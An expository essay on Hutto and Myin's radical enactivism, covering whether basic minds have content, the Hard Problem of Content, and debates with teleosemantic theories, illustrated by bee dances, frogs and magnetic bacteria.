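# Radical enactivism on basic cognition, propositional content and what language and narrative add to the mind

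## What do radical enactivists deny, and what do they accept?

Daniel Hutto, of the University of Wollongong in Australia, and Erik Myin, of the University of Antwerp in Belgium, developed radical enactivism, a position in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science that they call radically enactive (or embodied) cognition, or REC. Radical enactivists hold that the most basic kinds of thinking, perceiving and remembering consist in a creature's active dealings with its surroundings, and that these dealings don't require the creature to represent the world as being one way or another. They think states that can be true or false arise only with language and the shared practices around it.

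### Directedness, content and propositions

Most of the argument depends on a few terms, and an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm can illustrate nearly all of them. A dog chases a cat, which leaps into a tree. The dog circles the trunk, barking, and keeps barking after the cat slips away unnoticed. Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, asks what, if anything, the dog believes.

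The dog's state of mind is about the cat, or the cat's being in the tree. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality. A representation would be something more specific, a physical state inside the dog that stands for the cat's being in the tree and helps to steer what the dog does. Such a state would have content, which means that, like a sentence, it would present things as being a certain way and so could be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Its correctness conditions are the way the world would have to be for it to be true or accurate. If its content is that the cat is up the tree, the dog is mistaken once the cat has gone.

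A proposition is a content that a that-clause can state, such as "that the cat is up the tree". Propositions stand in logical relations to one another. For example, if the cat is up the tree, then something is up the tree. A person may believe, hope or fear that the cat is up the tree, and philosophers call each of these a propositional attitude. A proposition can be true or false, but the situation it concerns, here a cat in a tree, is a piece of the world and is neither. Hutto borrows this point from William James, who wrote in 1909, "Realities are not true, they are: and beliefs are true of them".

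Intensionality, spelled with an "s", is sensitivity to how something is described. Hutto compares the sentences "The author of *1984* is George Orwell" and "The author of *1984* is Eric Blair". George Orwell was Blair's pen name, so the two names have the same extension, meaning that they pick out the same man. They differ in intension, roughly the way in which each presents him. A reader who doesn't know that Orwell is a pen name may believe the first sentence and deny the second, so a report of what she believes can turn from true to false when one name replaces the other. Shaking hands is not sensitive in this way, since anyone who shook Orwell's hand also shook Blair's, whether or not they knew it.

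Some philosophers call the thing a belief is about its "extensional content". Hutto calls it the target, and keeps the word "content" for what someone believes about the target. The distinction matters in the case of a dog that has chased a cat up a tree. Everyone can agree that the cat is the target, but it is less clear how the dog thinks of the cat. Hutto asks whether the dog would have had a different belief if it had chased a squirrel up the same tree. Perhaps it believes only that "something chaseable" is up there. Nothing in its behaviour seems to settle the matter. The philosopher Peter Carruthers replies that the difficulty arises because we are forcing adult human concepts onto a thought that has its own. That is a fair reply as far as it goes. Our failure to find the right words does not show that the dog's state has no content, so Hutto needs further argument for that conclusion.

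### The standard view

Egan reports in *How to Think about Mental Content* that most theorists of cognition accept some version of representationalism, the view that human cognitive capacities are capacities to represent. Egan describes representations as physical, and so able to cause things to happen, and as having meaning.

This view models the mind on the computer. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017), in *Introduction: The Varieties of Enactivism*, trace part of its appeal to two results in logic. Gottlob Frege showed that formal rules for rearranging symbols can capture a broad class of valid inferences, and Alan Turing showed that a machine can follow any such set of rules. If thinking is inference, then a brain could think by being that sort of machine. In the dog's case, light would reach its eyes, and its brain would form states that represent edges and shapes and then a cat in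 a tree. These states would combine with what the dog remembers and wants, and the dog would bark. On the standard view, parts of the brain really do handle these contents, though no part has to understand them.

Carruthers defends one of the strongest versions of the view. He holds that a honeybee can think that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, and that this thought is built from separate concepts for nectar, distance, direction and hive. Donald Davidson, by contrast, held that only a creature with a language can have beliefs, so the dog has none. Both sides assume that a belief must have content. Hutto rejects this assumption, so he can say the dog has a belief without attributing propositional content to that belief.

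By the 1980s the computer model faced serious problems. Ward and colleagues mention its difficulty with flexible, context-sensitive intelligence and with seemingly elementary abilities, such as controlling movement and recognising things by sight. Meanwhile the roboticist Rodney Brooks was building machines at MIT with no central model of their surroundings. One of them, Herbert, roamed the laboratories collecting empty drink cans. Its behaviour came from many simple subsystems, each of which linked sensing to movement and could inhibit others. Herbert showed that some competent behaviour needs no inner map, but it is weak evidence about animals, because animals learn and Brooks's machines, as Matthen's critical notice of *Radicalizing Enactivism* points out, stored no information.

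### Three kinds of enactivism

Enactivism developed amid these doubts. According to *What Is Enactivism?* (2026), the word is now usually an umbrella term for any approach that centres its account of the mind on recurrent loops of sensing and moving. Writers commonly distinguish three versions.

Autopoietic enactivism descends most directly from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. "Autopoiesis" means self-production. A bacterium takes in nutrients and expels waste, and in doing so maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Sucrose is a molecule whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only for a creature with the right metabolism, so on this view the bacterium brings a world of significance into being by living in it. Defenders call this activity sense-making and regard it as the beginnings of mind. They do not much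 like the label "autopoietic enactivism", which Hutto and Myin use for their view. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, call it potentially misleading because their central concept is autonomy, the way a living system makes itself a distinct individual and sustains itself, and because the theory has moved some way from the original idea of autopoiesis.

Sensorimotor enactivism, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë set out in 2001, is mainly a theory of perceptual experience. Someone looking at a tomato receives light only from the facing side, yet sees a whole, solid tomato. According to the theory, this is because she has a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if she moved or turned it round. Noë compares seeing to reading a newspaper online, where the computer fetches each article when the reader wants it, without having to download the whole edition. Thompson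 (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, contrasts the two older versions of enactivism by what we are supposed to enact: the presence of things to us in the sensorimotor version, and a world in the other.

Radical enactivism began as a criticism of the sensorimotor version. In *Knowing what?*, Hutto (2005) argued that O'Regan and Noë present a theory of skill but fall back into the older way of thinking. If a perceiver must *know* how appearances vary with movement, the obvious form for this knowledge is a set of rules represented in the head. Hutto and Myin therefore drop the requirement for such knowledge. They also drop sense-making, at least where it implies that a bacterium creates and consumes meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* describes much of their work as subtractive, an attempt to find the smallest set of enactivist claims still worth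 defending. They keep the claim that cognition consists in interactions running through brain, body and environment, and that a creature's past interactions, together with its present surroundings, explain what it does now.

### The books

Hutto's *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008) is mainly about how children come to explain people's actions by their reasons. His answer, the Narrative Practice Hypothesis, is that they learn this through stories. *Radicalizing Enactivism: Basic Minds without Content*, by Hutto and Myin, is the main statement of REC. Most writers date it to 2013, though some reviews give 2012. *Evolving Enactivism: Basic Minds Meet Content* (2017) examines how contentless and contentful thinking combine in humans.

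In the late 1990s Hutto held that basic minds represent the world non-propositionally. Before these last two books, he gave that up for the stronger claim that basic minds have no content of any kind.

### What REC claims

Radical enactivists deny that basic cognition has content, but they accept that some other cognition does. Almost everything in the dispute depends on how much cognition counts as basic. Thompson (2018), in a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, takes the term to cover all cognitive activity except what involves public language and cultural symbol systems. Basic cognition then includes what bacteria and dogs do, and much of what human adults do, including a good deal of seeing, imagining and remembering. A basic mind can still be directed at things, and Hutto and Myin call this contentless directedness ur-intentionality.

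Radical enactivists often state their position as the denial that cognition *necessarily* involves content. That thesis is modest, since a single example of contentless cognition would establish it. Radical enactivism also makes the stronger claim that no basic cognition involves content. The main reason for this claim is what Hutto and Myin call the Hard Problem of Content, the difficulty of explaining in purely naturalistic terms how any state of a creature without language could come to be true or false.

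REC also goes further than the claim that psychologists can sometimes explain behaviour without ascribing content to brain processes. Raleigh accepts that claim in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, and attributes to Hutto and Myin the stronger claim that ascribing such content is a theoretical confusion. Successful robots and models without representations support the weaker claim, but the stronger one has to rest on philosophical argument.

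REC accepts that beliefs and other contentful states exist, so it is not a form of eliminativism, which denies this. On this view, the owner who judges that the cat is up the tree has a belief that is true or false in the ordinary way. In the 2013 book, Hutto and Myin grant that at least creatures with a language can have thoughts that are "genuinely contentful", and that some important kinds of cognition depend on how propositional attitudes interact. In the introduction to *Evolving Enactivism*, they contrast their view with that of the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who treats intentionality and content as illusions. They write that they are not "content deniers" and therefore owe an account of where content comes from.

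Noë (2021), in *The enactive approach*, accuses Hutto and Myin of both reductionism and eliminativism. His concern is that they leave out the presence of the world in experience. Hutto and Myin (2021), in *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, reply that they do not deny experience, presence or the world. Whoever is right about experience, the charge of eliminativism does not hold for content.

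Hutto even applies the word "belief" to the dog. He argues that everyday talk of belief covers both "pure intentional attitudes", which target a situation without any content, and propositional attitudes, which need language. Adults have both, and the two can conflict. Someone may sincerely hold that people of all races deserve equal respect and still flinch at the faces of people of some races. Hutto interprets this as a tension between a contentful belief and a contentless one, which would explain why the person is not contradicting herself and why argument does little to remove the flinch. Tamar Gendler had already proposed that the flinch comes from an "alief", an automatic, belief-like state that does have content. Both proposals fit the behaviour, so cases like this cannot decide between them.

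### More than sentences

REC denies that basic minds have any content, including content that no sentence captures. It also rules out reference and every other condition that a state could meet or fail to meet by matching the world. Many philosophers believe in content that no sentence captures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* gives perceptual experience as a common example, and compares it to an image that a thousand words could not express. A picture of a cat, for instance, can be accurate or inaccurate without being a sentence. Readers sometimes think REC denies basic minds only sentence-like content. This is an easy mistake to make because Hutto writes a great deal about propositional attitudes, and in the late 1990s he did deny only that kind of content.

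The Müller-Lyer illusion shows how much that involves. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer than the other. Someone who denied only propositional content could still call the experience inaccurate, as one calls a distorted photograph inaccurate. Hutto and Myin reject even this, writing that perceptual experiences are "in and of themselves" neither accurate nor inaccurate. Campbell (2014), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, finds the position very hard to sustain, because if the lines look unequal but are equal, it is unclear what "inaccurate" could mean that would not apply. The objection has real force against REC, though it would have none against a view that denied only propositional content.

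Thompson objects to how Hutto and Myin use the word "content". Phenomenologists, who study the structure of lived experience, count the way a thing appears to a creature as part of the content of its experience, and many of them deny that this content is a representation. On their usage, the dog's state has content simply because the cat appears to the dog as something to chase. Hutto and Myin reply that most analytic philosophers take content to entail correctness conditions, so the wider usage would only cause confusion. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, since neither side thinks the dog has an inner stand-in for the cat. Thompson also complains that REC offers no argument against such appearances in basic minds. Hutto and Myin may not want to make one, since Roberts (2013), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, notes that they accept that things look or feel a certain way to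 a perceiver and deny only that she thereby represents anything as being that way.

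## How does basic representation differ from propositional content?

Hutto has not always denied content to basic minds. In *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* (1998), he credited even a honeybee's dance with a kind of content. He thought the dance could be correct or incorrect, but not true or false. He and Myin now hold that it has no content at all. To judge how far apart these positions are, we need to distinguish four relations that philosophers have called representation: covariation, directedness, semantic content and propositional content.

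### From smoke to sentences

Smoke covaries with fire, meaning that the two reliably occur together. An observer can therefore learn about a fire from its smoke. But smoke has no function, so it can't fail to perform one. If someone mistakes fog from a fog machine for smoke and calls the fire brigade, only that person has made an error.

Directedness requires more than covariation. Two things can covary only if both exist, but a creature can be directed at something that is not there. A foraging bee's flight is for finding nectar, even if someone has mown the meadow and there is none. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, gives the example of a thought about the Fountain of Youth, which is about the fountain although no fountain exists. He treats directedness and content as separate properties. A sentence always has both, but he suggests that an emotion can be directed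 at something without having content.

A street map of New York has semantic content. It presents the streets as running in certain ways, and if the printer has put Broadway in the wrong place, the map is inaccurate there. Unlike a sentence, it has no part that means "not" or "if", and it can be accurate in one corner and badly wrong in another. Many philosophers think perceived scenes have this sort of content too.

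Propositional content has logical relations that a map's content lacks. Someone reading a map can conclude that Broadway and Fifth Avenue meet, but only after putting what she sees into propositions. According to REC, basic minds have neither kind of content.

Raleigh uses a drawing of a house to argue that something can represent without having correctness conditions. The drawing's owner uses it on Monday as a record of a real building, on Tuesday as a blueprint, and on Wednesday to ask whether there is a house like it in Bochum. The drawing depicts the same type of building each time, but it is accurate or inaccurate only on Monday. Wednesday's use is harder for Hutto and Myin to explain than Tuesday's. They can say the blueprint has content, because they count conditions of satisfaction of any kind as enough for content, and builders can satisfy a blueprint or fail to.

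### The dispute over nonconceptual content

The modern debate goes back to Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that a perceptual experience represents the world in a certain way, and so is true or false, before the perceiver applies concepts to it in making a judgement. A person choosing paint, for example, can distinguish more shades than she has concepts for.

John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that a judgement endorses conceptual content that the experience already has. If the look of a wall gives someone a reason to believe that it is red, the look must be able to support a belief, and McDowell thought that nothing without conceptual content could do so. To suppose otherwise is to accept what Wilfrid Sellars had called the Myth of the Given, the idea that raw experience can justify beliefs by itself. McDowell accused Evans of using the word "content"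 to hide this problem.

Hutto agreed with Evans that concepts begin at judgement, but he also agreed with McDowell that Evans could not simply assume experiences that are already true or false. Against McDowell's side, he objected that if even the most basic experience is conceptual, someone has to explain where the concepts came from. Jerry Fodor took the most primitive concepts to be innate, but Hutto thought this explained nothing about their origin. He wanted a kind of content that infants and animals could have without concepts, so that it could help explain how children acquire concepts.

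He took an example from Ronald Chrisley. An infant who does not yet grasp that things still exist when out of sight may represent a glass in front of her. When she hears her mother's voice, she may also represent her mother as behind her. But she can't represent the glass as behind her. Her states therefore violate Evans's generality constraint on conceptual thought, under which anyone who can think that *a* is F must be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G of which she has a conception. This means the states aren't made up of freely recombinable concepts. Chrisley calls them pre-objective, because they present the world without presenting it as something that exists independently of the infant.

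Adrian Cussins had described a pre-objective form of content, which Christopher Peacocke said lacks correctness conditions. Anyone who wants to explain how truth and reference come into thought faces a dilemma here. They can't use truth and reference to say what basic content is, since that would assume what they set out to explain. But without truth and reference, it is unclear what could make a basic state correct or incorrect. If nothing could, the state doesn't present the world as being any particular way, and there seems little reason to say that it has content.

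Cussins tried to avoid this problem by starting from a creature's embodied experience of dealing with its surroundings. Hutto did not see how experience alone could solve it. He looked instead for correctness conditions that are not truth conditions, and he thought biology could supply them.

### Correctness without truth

The biology came from Ruth Millikan's theory, biosemantics. It is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which biological functions determine what a state represents. Millikan starts from a device's proper function, which is roughly the effect that explains why earlier devices of its kind survived and multiplied. A device's proper function therefore depends on its history, and the device can fail to perform it nearly every time. For example, the function of a sperm's tail is to help the sperm reach an ovum, although very few sperm ever do.

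Millikan's simplest bearers of content are what she calls intentional icons. Hutto gives three conditions for being one:

- The icon is adapted to some feature of the world.
- A mathematical rule maps the icon onto that feature.
- The icon has the function of guiding a cooperating device, its "consumer", as the consumer performs its own function.

Her favourite example is the dance a honeybee performs when she returns to the hive. The angle between the bee's run and the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the flowers, and the longer the run, the farther away the flowers are. If she runs 40 degrees to the right of vertical, the watching bees should fly 40 degrees to the right of the sun. These bees are the consumers, and their task is to get to the nectar. The dance is both indicative, since it maps onto the nectar's position, and imperative, since it sends the other bees there.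 Even a dance that no bee has performed before has a function. Hutto compares it to a photocopier, which has the general function of copying whatever is on the glass and so acquires the function of copying the particular page placed there.

None of the three conditions depends on how often dances match the position of nectar. Millikan explicitly says that an icon need not covary with what it maps. A dance that sends bees to a bare hillside has still gone wrong, because dances spread among bees by leading them to food.

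Hutto accepted all of this but objected to what Millikan did with it. She holds that icons are true or false, and she wants to base a correspondence theory of truth on such mappings. However, she does not think that bees have beliefs like ours. In her view, only representations that respect the law of non-contradiction, and so can serve in logical inference, have propositional content, and a bee reacts to the nectar's location without identifying it. Hutto asked what could then be true, since he thought that truth belongs to propositions and the bee has none. He therefore proposed a "modest" biosemantics, in which the dance is correct if it maps onto the world as past successful dances did, but this kind of correctness falls short of truth.

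It is hard to say what the content of such a state would be. Mark Rowlands suggested in 1997 that animals detect affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer a particular creature. The surface of a lake, for example, affords support to a water bug but not to a horse. On this proposal, a rattlesnake's prey detector might have the content "eatability, there!" Hutto liked the idea but warned against crediting the snake with a concept of eatability. He wrote that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error but has not mistaken the pellet for a fly, because it doesn't classify things at all.

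Hutto's argument against Millikan may well succeed for truth, but it does not apply to accuracy. A map can be inaccurate even though it contains no propositions, and a bee dance, with its rule for direction and distance, looks much like a very simple map. The 1998 paper does not explain how its correctness conditions differ from a map's accuracy conditions.

### Farah's homework

The same paper offers a test for propositional content. Farah believes that her homework is due on 21 March. That day is tomorrow and also the first day of spring, but Farah doesn't know when spring begins. She agrees that the homework is due on 21 March and that it is due tomorrow, but she denies that it is due on the first day of spring.

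All three descriptions refer to the same day, so her refusal is evidence of the same sensitivity to description as in the Orwell and Blair case. Hutto calls this an intensionality test.

Following Donald Davidson, he also concludes that such content comes from a pattern of related beliefs. Farah's belief about the deadline, for example, depends partly on her other beliefs, such as what today's date is. If she learned that spring begins on 21 March, she would accept the third description too, and her conception of the day would be richer. Similarly, two people who call Scotland beautiful mean the same thing only if they agree on a fair amount else, for instance that Scotland is north of England and that slugs are not beautiful. They don't have to share a fixed list of beliefs, but without some such pattern there is no propositional content to compare.

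Bees and frogs can't take the test, because they don't use descriptions and so can't accept one description of a target while rejecting another. An experimenter could replace the nectar with sugar water and watch whether the bees still come. This would show which features attract them, but it would change the target, whereas in Farah's case the day stays the same and only the description varies. The description "nectar" is ours, and we use it because nectar figures in the explanation of why bees dance. Hutto cites Wittgenstein, who asks whether a dog that believes its master is at the door could also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. The dog can't express the difference between these beliefs by scratching at the door.

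The test is good evidence that Farah has propositional content, but a creature's inability to take it is much weaker evidence that the creature lacks such content. A completely paralysed person can't take it either, and we don't conclude that he has stopped believing things. Hutto needs Davidson's stronger claim that having propositional content consists in having a place in a rich pattern of other contents, and that only language makes the pattern rich enough. Peter Carruthers, who credits bees with structured thoughts, would reject this.

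Even if Davidson is right, the argument applies only to propositional content. The intensionality test depends on a subject's assent, so it cannot be applied to maps, yet maps can be inaccurate. The case of Farah therefore supports the weaker of Hutto's two claims, that basic representation is not propositional, but not the stronger claim that basic minds have no content.

### What changed by 2013

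Hutto had already abandoned nonconceptual content by the time of *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008). REC extended that rejection to correctness conditions of every kind.

Hutto and Myin keep the biological part of the account almost unchanged. They still use a creature's evolutionary history to explain what its response targets, and they still accept that the response can fail. But they deny that this is a failure of truth or accuracy. A heart that stops pumping has failed in its function, but no one would call it inaccurate. A misdirected bee dance differs from the heart in having a target, and on REC's account that is the only relevant difference. Hutto and Myin add that even if a theorist can assign contents to frogs and bees in a principled way, doing so explains nothing further, because sensitivity to covariations and a history of selection already account for what the animals do.

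In 1998 Hutto argued that the ability to malfunction is not enough for representation, and that a device must also have the function of directing the organism at something outside it. He was willing to say that a device meeting both conditions had content. Since 2013 he has described the same two conditions as giving ur-intentionality, which is directedness without content. It is hard to find any fact about the bee that Hutto asserted in 1998 and later denied. He seems mainly to have decided that "content" and "correctness" were the wrong words for this kind of directedness.

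For human perception, the change is more than terminological. The 1998 paper treats the Müller-Lyer illusion as an example of nonconceptual content, but Hutto and Myin now refuse to call the illusion inaccurate. They therefore give up the possibility that a person could see the world inaccurately without making any judgement.

Critics have suspected that the dispute over REC as a whole is merely verbal. In the blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, Gualtiero Piccinini (2014) objects that Hutto and Myin won't call anything less than linguistic meaning "representation", even where theories like Millikan's explain it perfectly well. He asks whether the rest of us may say "schmepresentations" if they dislike the word. Hutto replied in the comments that those theories may completely explain truth-conditional content, explain some other kind of content, or explain only a special involvement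 between an organism and parts of its environment. He argued that the choice among these concerns what properties cognition has, so it can't be a matter of words.

The middle verdict is more or less the view Hutto held in 1998. His reply depends heavily on "some other kind of content" involving more than function and directedness. If it does not, the middle and last verdicts differ only in wording.

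The neuroscientist Eric Thomson raised a harder case in a comment on Hutto and Myin's account of ur-intentionality. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without vocalising. It sings badly at first, then slowly corrects itself until its song matches the one it heard. A bird that is already deaf when it starts to practise never achieves that match. Thomson concludes that the brain stores a representation of the song and uses the mismatch between it and the bird's own singing to guide learning. Myin answered that hearing the adult changes the young bird's brain, that the changes correspond to the song and affect later learning, and that none of this requires content. Both accept the experiments, but they disagree about whether a structure that corresponds to a song and helps the bird reproduce it is thereby an accurate or inaccurate representation of it, which more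 recordings from birds' brains would not obviously settle.

Raleigh sees a problem here for REC in particular. If a dispute is merely verbal, neither side is deeply confused, but Hutto and Myin accuse their opponents of a theoretical confusion. They write, for instance, that neural activity is "informationally sensitive" but that the brain does not pick up information. Raleigh sees little difference between these claims, and he thinks Hutto and Myin need to show that the difference will matter to science. They reply that small adjustments to a theory sometimes require large changes in thinking. This is true, but Raleigh points out that most small adjustments do not require such changes.

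Rowlands, whose account of affordances Hutto had admired, is more dismissive. In *Arguing about representation*, Rowlands (2017) argues that the question of whether cognition requires representations is probably spurious, and that trying to answer it has no practical or theoretical use. Hutto and Myin (2018) concede that the general question is pointless, because people mean too many different things by "representation", but they maintain that it is worth investigating once someone specifies which properties a representation must have.

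Radical enactivists stipulate that content must have correctness conditions. This makes the stronger claim specific enough to be false, since a single creature without language whose perceptions or memories were accurate or inaccurate would refute it, whatever anyone called them. So Hutto's change of mind about the bee was largely a change of terminology, but the thesis he arrived at is substantive wherever we have independent reasons to speak of accuracy. The obvious places to look for such reasons are perception and navigation.

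### Content without belief

*Being clear on content* (Coelho Mollo, 2015) comments on an article in which Hutto and Glenda Satne proposed a division of labour. Theories based on biology would explain how creatures come to be directed at things, and theories based on social practice would explain how some of those creatures come to have content.

Coelho Mollo agrees with much of this. Some bacteria contain tiny magnetic structures that make them sensitive to the Earth's magnetic field and so help them leave toxic surroundings. Philosophers have argued over what these structures represent, but he thinks they represent nothing. He objects that Hutto and Satne leave no room for anything between such bacteria and creatures with beliefs and desires. He places what he calls representational content there. It belongs to states such as the activity of edge detectors in the visual cortex, or the spatial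 map in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation and memory. The rat's map is hard to state in a that-clause, but on most accounts it represents the layout of a region.

Social practice is a poor explanation of such content, because animals that live alone and humans who grew up in isolation would have to do without it. Coelho Mollo thinks perception gives them content anyway. Following Tyler Burge, he argues that a perceiver responds to things in the world as the causes of her sensory stimulation, not just to the stimulation itself, and so she can be wrong about those things. Natural selection could explain how creatures acquired this ability, just as it explains simpler kinds of sensitivity. He also cites the psychologist Susan Carey's theory of core cognition, on which infants have innate representations of objects, number and agents. If Carey is right, some conceptual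 content does not depend on social practice. Coelho Mollo finds the evidence for her theory impressive, though not conclusive.

Hutto once filled this gap with a notion of basic content. In his 1998 paper, evolution sets the correctness conditions of this content, which requires neither language nor belief. It covers simpler cases than Coelho Mollo's notion does, including the bee's dance and the frog's snap, but it would have answered the complaint that animals and infants have nothing between bare directedness and full belief.

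By 2013 Hutto and Myin had deliberately extended their use of "content" beyond propositional content. In the exchange with Piccinini, Hutto explained that they take there to be content wherever there are conditions of satisfaction. He pointed out that *Radicalizing Enactivism* expressly considers content more primitive than that of propositional attitudes. A rat's map that was accurate or inaccurate would therefore count as having content. REC considers this kind of representational content and denies that rats have it.

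Coelho Mollo anticipated this answer and grants that his objection lapses for anyone who accepts REC. But the division of labour then requires rival schools to agree that most of mental life has no content, whereas Hutto and Satne, in inviting them to cooperate, had asked them only to stop assuming that all directedness involves content. Coelho Mollo also complained in 2015 that REC included little explanation of how creatures perceive, remember or plan without content. *Evolving Enactivism* has since addressed perceiving, imagining and remembering, in what Hutto and Myin call a first pass.

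Their reply to him clarifies what REC denies but gives no reason to believe it. They support the denial separately, by arguing that no combination of covariation and biological function amounts to a correctness condition. Coelho Mollo thinks they have shown, at most, that no one has yet given a satisfying account of how such a combination could.

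## Why might natural signs and biological functions not be enough for content?

Hutto and Myin address the Hard Problem of Content, their main argument against content in basic minds, to explanatory naturalists, philosophers who want to explain the mind using only what the sciences already recognise. Alksnis (2016), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, quotes their shortest statement of it, that "informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism". Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, complains that the book never defines the problem explicitly. One way to reconstruct the argument is as follows:

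1. A state has content only if it has correctness conditions.
2. The only information that nature offers a creature without language is covariation, which is plentiful.
3. Covariation sets no correctness conditions.
4. So covariation is not content, and cognition cannot begin with a creature picking up content from its surroundings.
5. Biological functions add standards of success, but these are not correctness conditions, and nothing else in nature before language does better.
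6. Theorists may credit a state with content only if natural facts give it that content and the content helps to explain something.
7. So theorists have no good reason to credit basic minds with content.

REC's claim that basic minds have no content goes a little further than step 7. To reach it, Hutto and Myin add that we can fully explain how basic minds deal with the world without mentioning content.

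### Covariation

The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age. Hutto and Myin say that one state of affairs carries information about another if the two covary lawfully, or reliably enough. In this sense, the rings carried information about the tree's age before anyone counted them, but they, like smoke, can't be wrong.

Miłkowski agrees and adds that covariation runs in both directions, whereas representation need not. The tree's age covaries with its rings just as the rings covary with its age, but nobody would say that the age represents the rings. Everything also covaries with itself, but very few things represent themselves.

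A state can't simply represent whatever causes it, because then it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with Joan, who usually comes to believe that there is a cat in front of her because there is one, but on one occasion forms the belief because of a small fox. We want to say that she is mistaken. But if the belief represents whatever causes it, it represents that there is a cat or a small fox, and Joan is right. The same reasoning applies to any other cause that we might have counted as producing an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

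Textbooks often describe the brain as extracting information from light, storing it and retrieving it later. If the information is only covariation, the light contains no message to extract. Roberts presents this as a dilemma for believers in content. They can accept that information is only covariation, in which case it isn't content. Or they can treat content as a basic feature of nature that nothing else explains, as David Chalmers treats the qualities of conscious experience, but then they have given up trying to explain it.

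Few people now dispute premise 3, that covariation sets no correctness conditions. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, notes that Wilfrid Sellars made much the same point in 1956. Iron reliably responds to damp by rusting, and a parrot might learn to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, but the parrot doesn't know what follows from a thing's being red. Sellars thought that content requires a grasp of such consequences. But this is a requirement for propositional content, so a parrot that fails to meet it might still see things accurately or inaccurately.

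### Functions and mistakes

Biological functions seem to supply the standard that covariation lacks, because a device can fail to perform its proper function. A damaged pineal gland, for example, may fail to release the hormone melatonin.

Fred Dretske used this idea to explain error. He began with indication, a strict form of covariation in which, given suitable background conditions, one state never occurs without the other. A state therefore cannot indicate something that is not the case. But a device can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it. While a car's fuel gauge works, a needle at the halfway mark indicates that the tank is half full. If the needle sticks there and the tank runs dry, the needle no longer indicates the fuel level, but indicating it is still its function. Dretske can say that the needle's position still means "half full" and so misrepresents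 the tank.

Miłkowski thinks Dretske solved the Hard Problem decades ago. He accepts that covariation is not content, but denies that any serious theorist today thinks it is. In his view, a state gets its content from its *function* of indicating, so he rejects premise 5. He gives the example of someone whose damaged visual system makes them see bizarre figures that aren't there. The system's activity has the function of indicating what is in the scene. What it would indicate if the system worked properly determines its content, and that content is false because nothing in the scene matches it. He admits that Dretske's account has faults, including an imprecise notion of function, but thinks it succeeds in principle.

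Hutto and Myin need not accept Miłkowski's claim that to indicate that the tank is half full is already to ascribe a property to the tank. He concludes from this that indication has satisfaction conditions before we mention functions. But if indication is only a strict kind of covariation, he has already conceded that it has no such conditions. A device whose function is to covary with something fails when it stops doing so, and Hutto and Myin can call this a malfunction like the pineal gland's. Drivers read fuel gauges, which may be why we are inclined to say that a faulty one does more than malfunction.

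Dretske's natural example, which Coelho Mollo also discusses, is magnetic bacteria, whose internal magnets no one reads as signs. Oxygen kills these bacteria, and their magnets pull them down towards ocean sediment that contains none. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up into oxygen and die. They have made an error if the function of their magnets is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that this is not a clear case of error, because both descriptions fit the history of the bacteria equally well.

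Jerry Fodor tried to explain error without relying on functions. On his theory, foxes cause thoughts like Joan's only because cats do, whereas cats would cause them even if foxes did not, and this makes her thought about cats. Roberts is surprised that *Radicalizing Enactivism* does not discuss this theory. Premise 5 is about everything in nature before language, so a survey that leaves out a leading candidate can't establish it.

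### Flies and black dots

Millikan's theory does not require strict indication. As in her account of the bee dance, she looks at the consumer of a signal and asks what had to be true for earlier consumers to do their job in the usual way. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys that have three alarm calls. They run into trees when they hear the first, look up when they hear the second and look down when they hear the third. These are good responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so on this theory each call is true when the matching predator is there.

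Millikan's theory also applies to signals inside a single animal. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that controls the tongue consumes it. The mechanism's function is to get food into the frog, and in the past it succeeded only when there was something edible where the tongue went. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means roughly that there is frog food at that place and time. It can have this meaning even if it is often false, and even though the frog's eye cannot detect nutrients.

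Fodor objected that natural selection does not favour this description over its rivals. He asked readers to suppose, unrealistically, that every fly in the frog's surroundings is a small, dark, moving thing and that every such thing is a fly. To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that 100 flies pass a frog in a day, and that it snaps at all of them and catches 60. Each fly it catches provides 2 units of energy, and each snap uses half a unit. The frog gains 120 units and uses 50, so it finishes the day 70 units ahead of a frog that never snaps.

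The same frog can also be described as snapping at small, dark, moving things. There are still 100 of them, and the frog still catches 60 and finishes 70 units ahead. Selection depends on the frog's gains and losses, which are the same under either description. But when the frog snaps at a black pellet that an experimenter flicks past, it has made a mistake only if its signal means "fly" rather than "small, dark, moving thing".

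The argument doesn't need Fodor's unrealistic assumption. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 moving specks are drifting seeds, which provide no energy, and that the frog still catches 60 per cent of whatever it snaps at. It catches 54 flies, gains 108 units of energy, uses 50 and finishes 58 ahead. A frog that ignored the seeds would finish 63 ahead, but perhaps no such frog ever lived. In that case, the frogs that spread were those that snapped at every speck, and they spread because most specks were food. Both facts are part of the explanation, so a theorist can mention either one when saying what the snapping is for.

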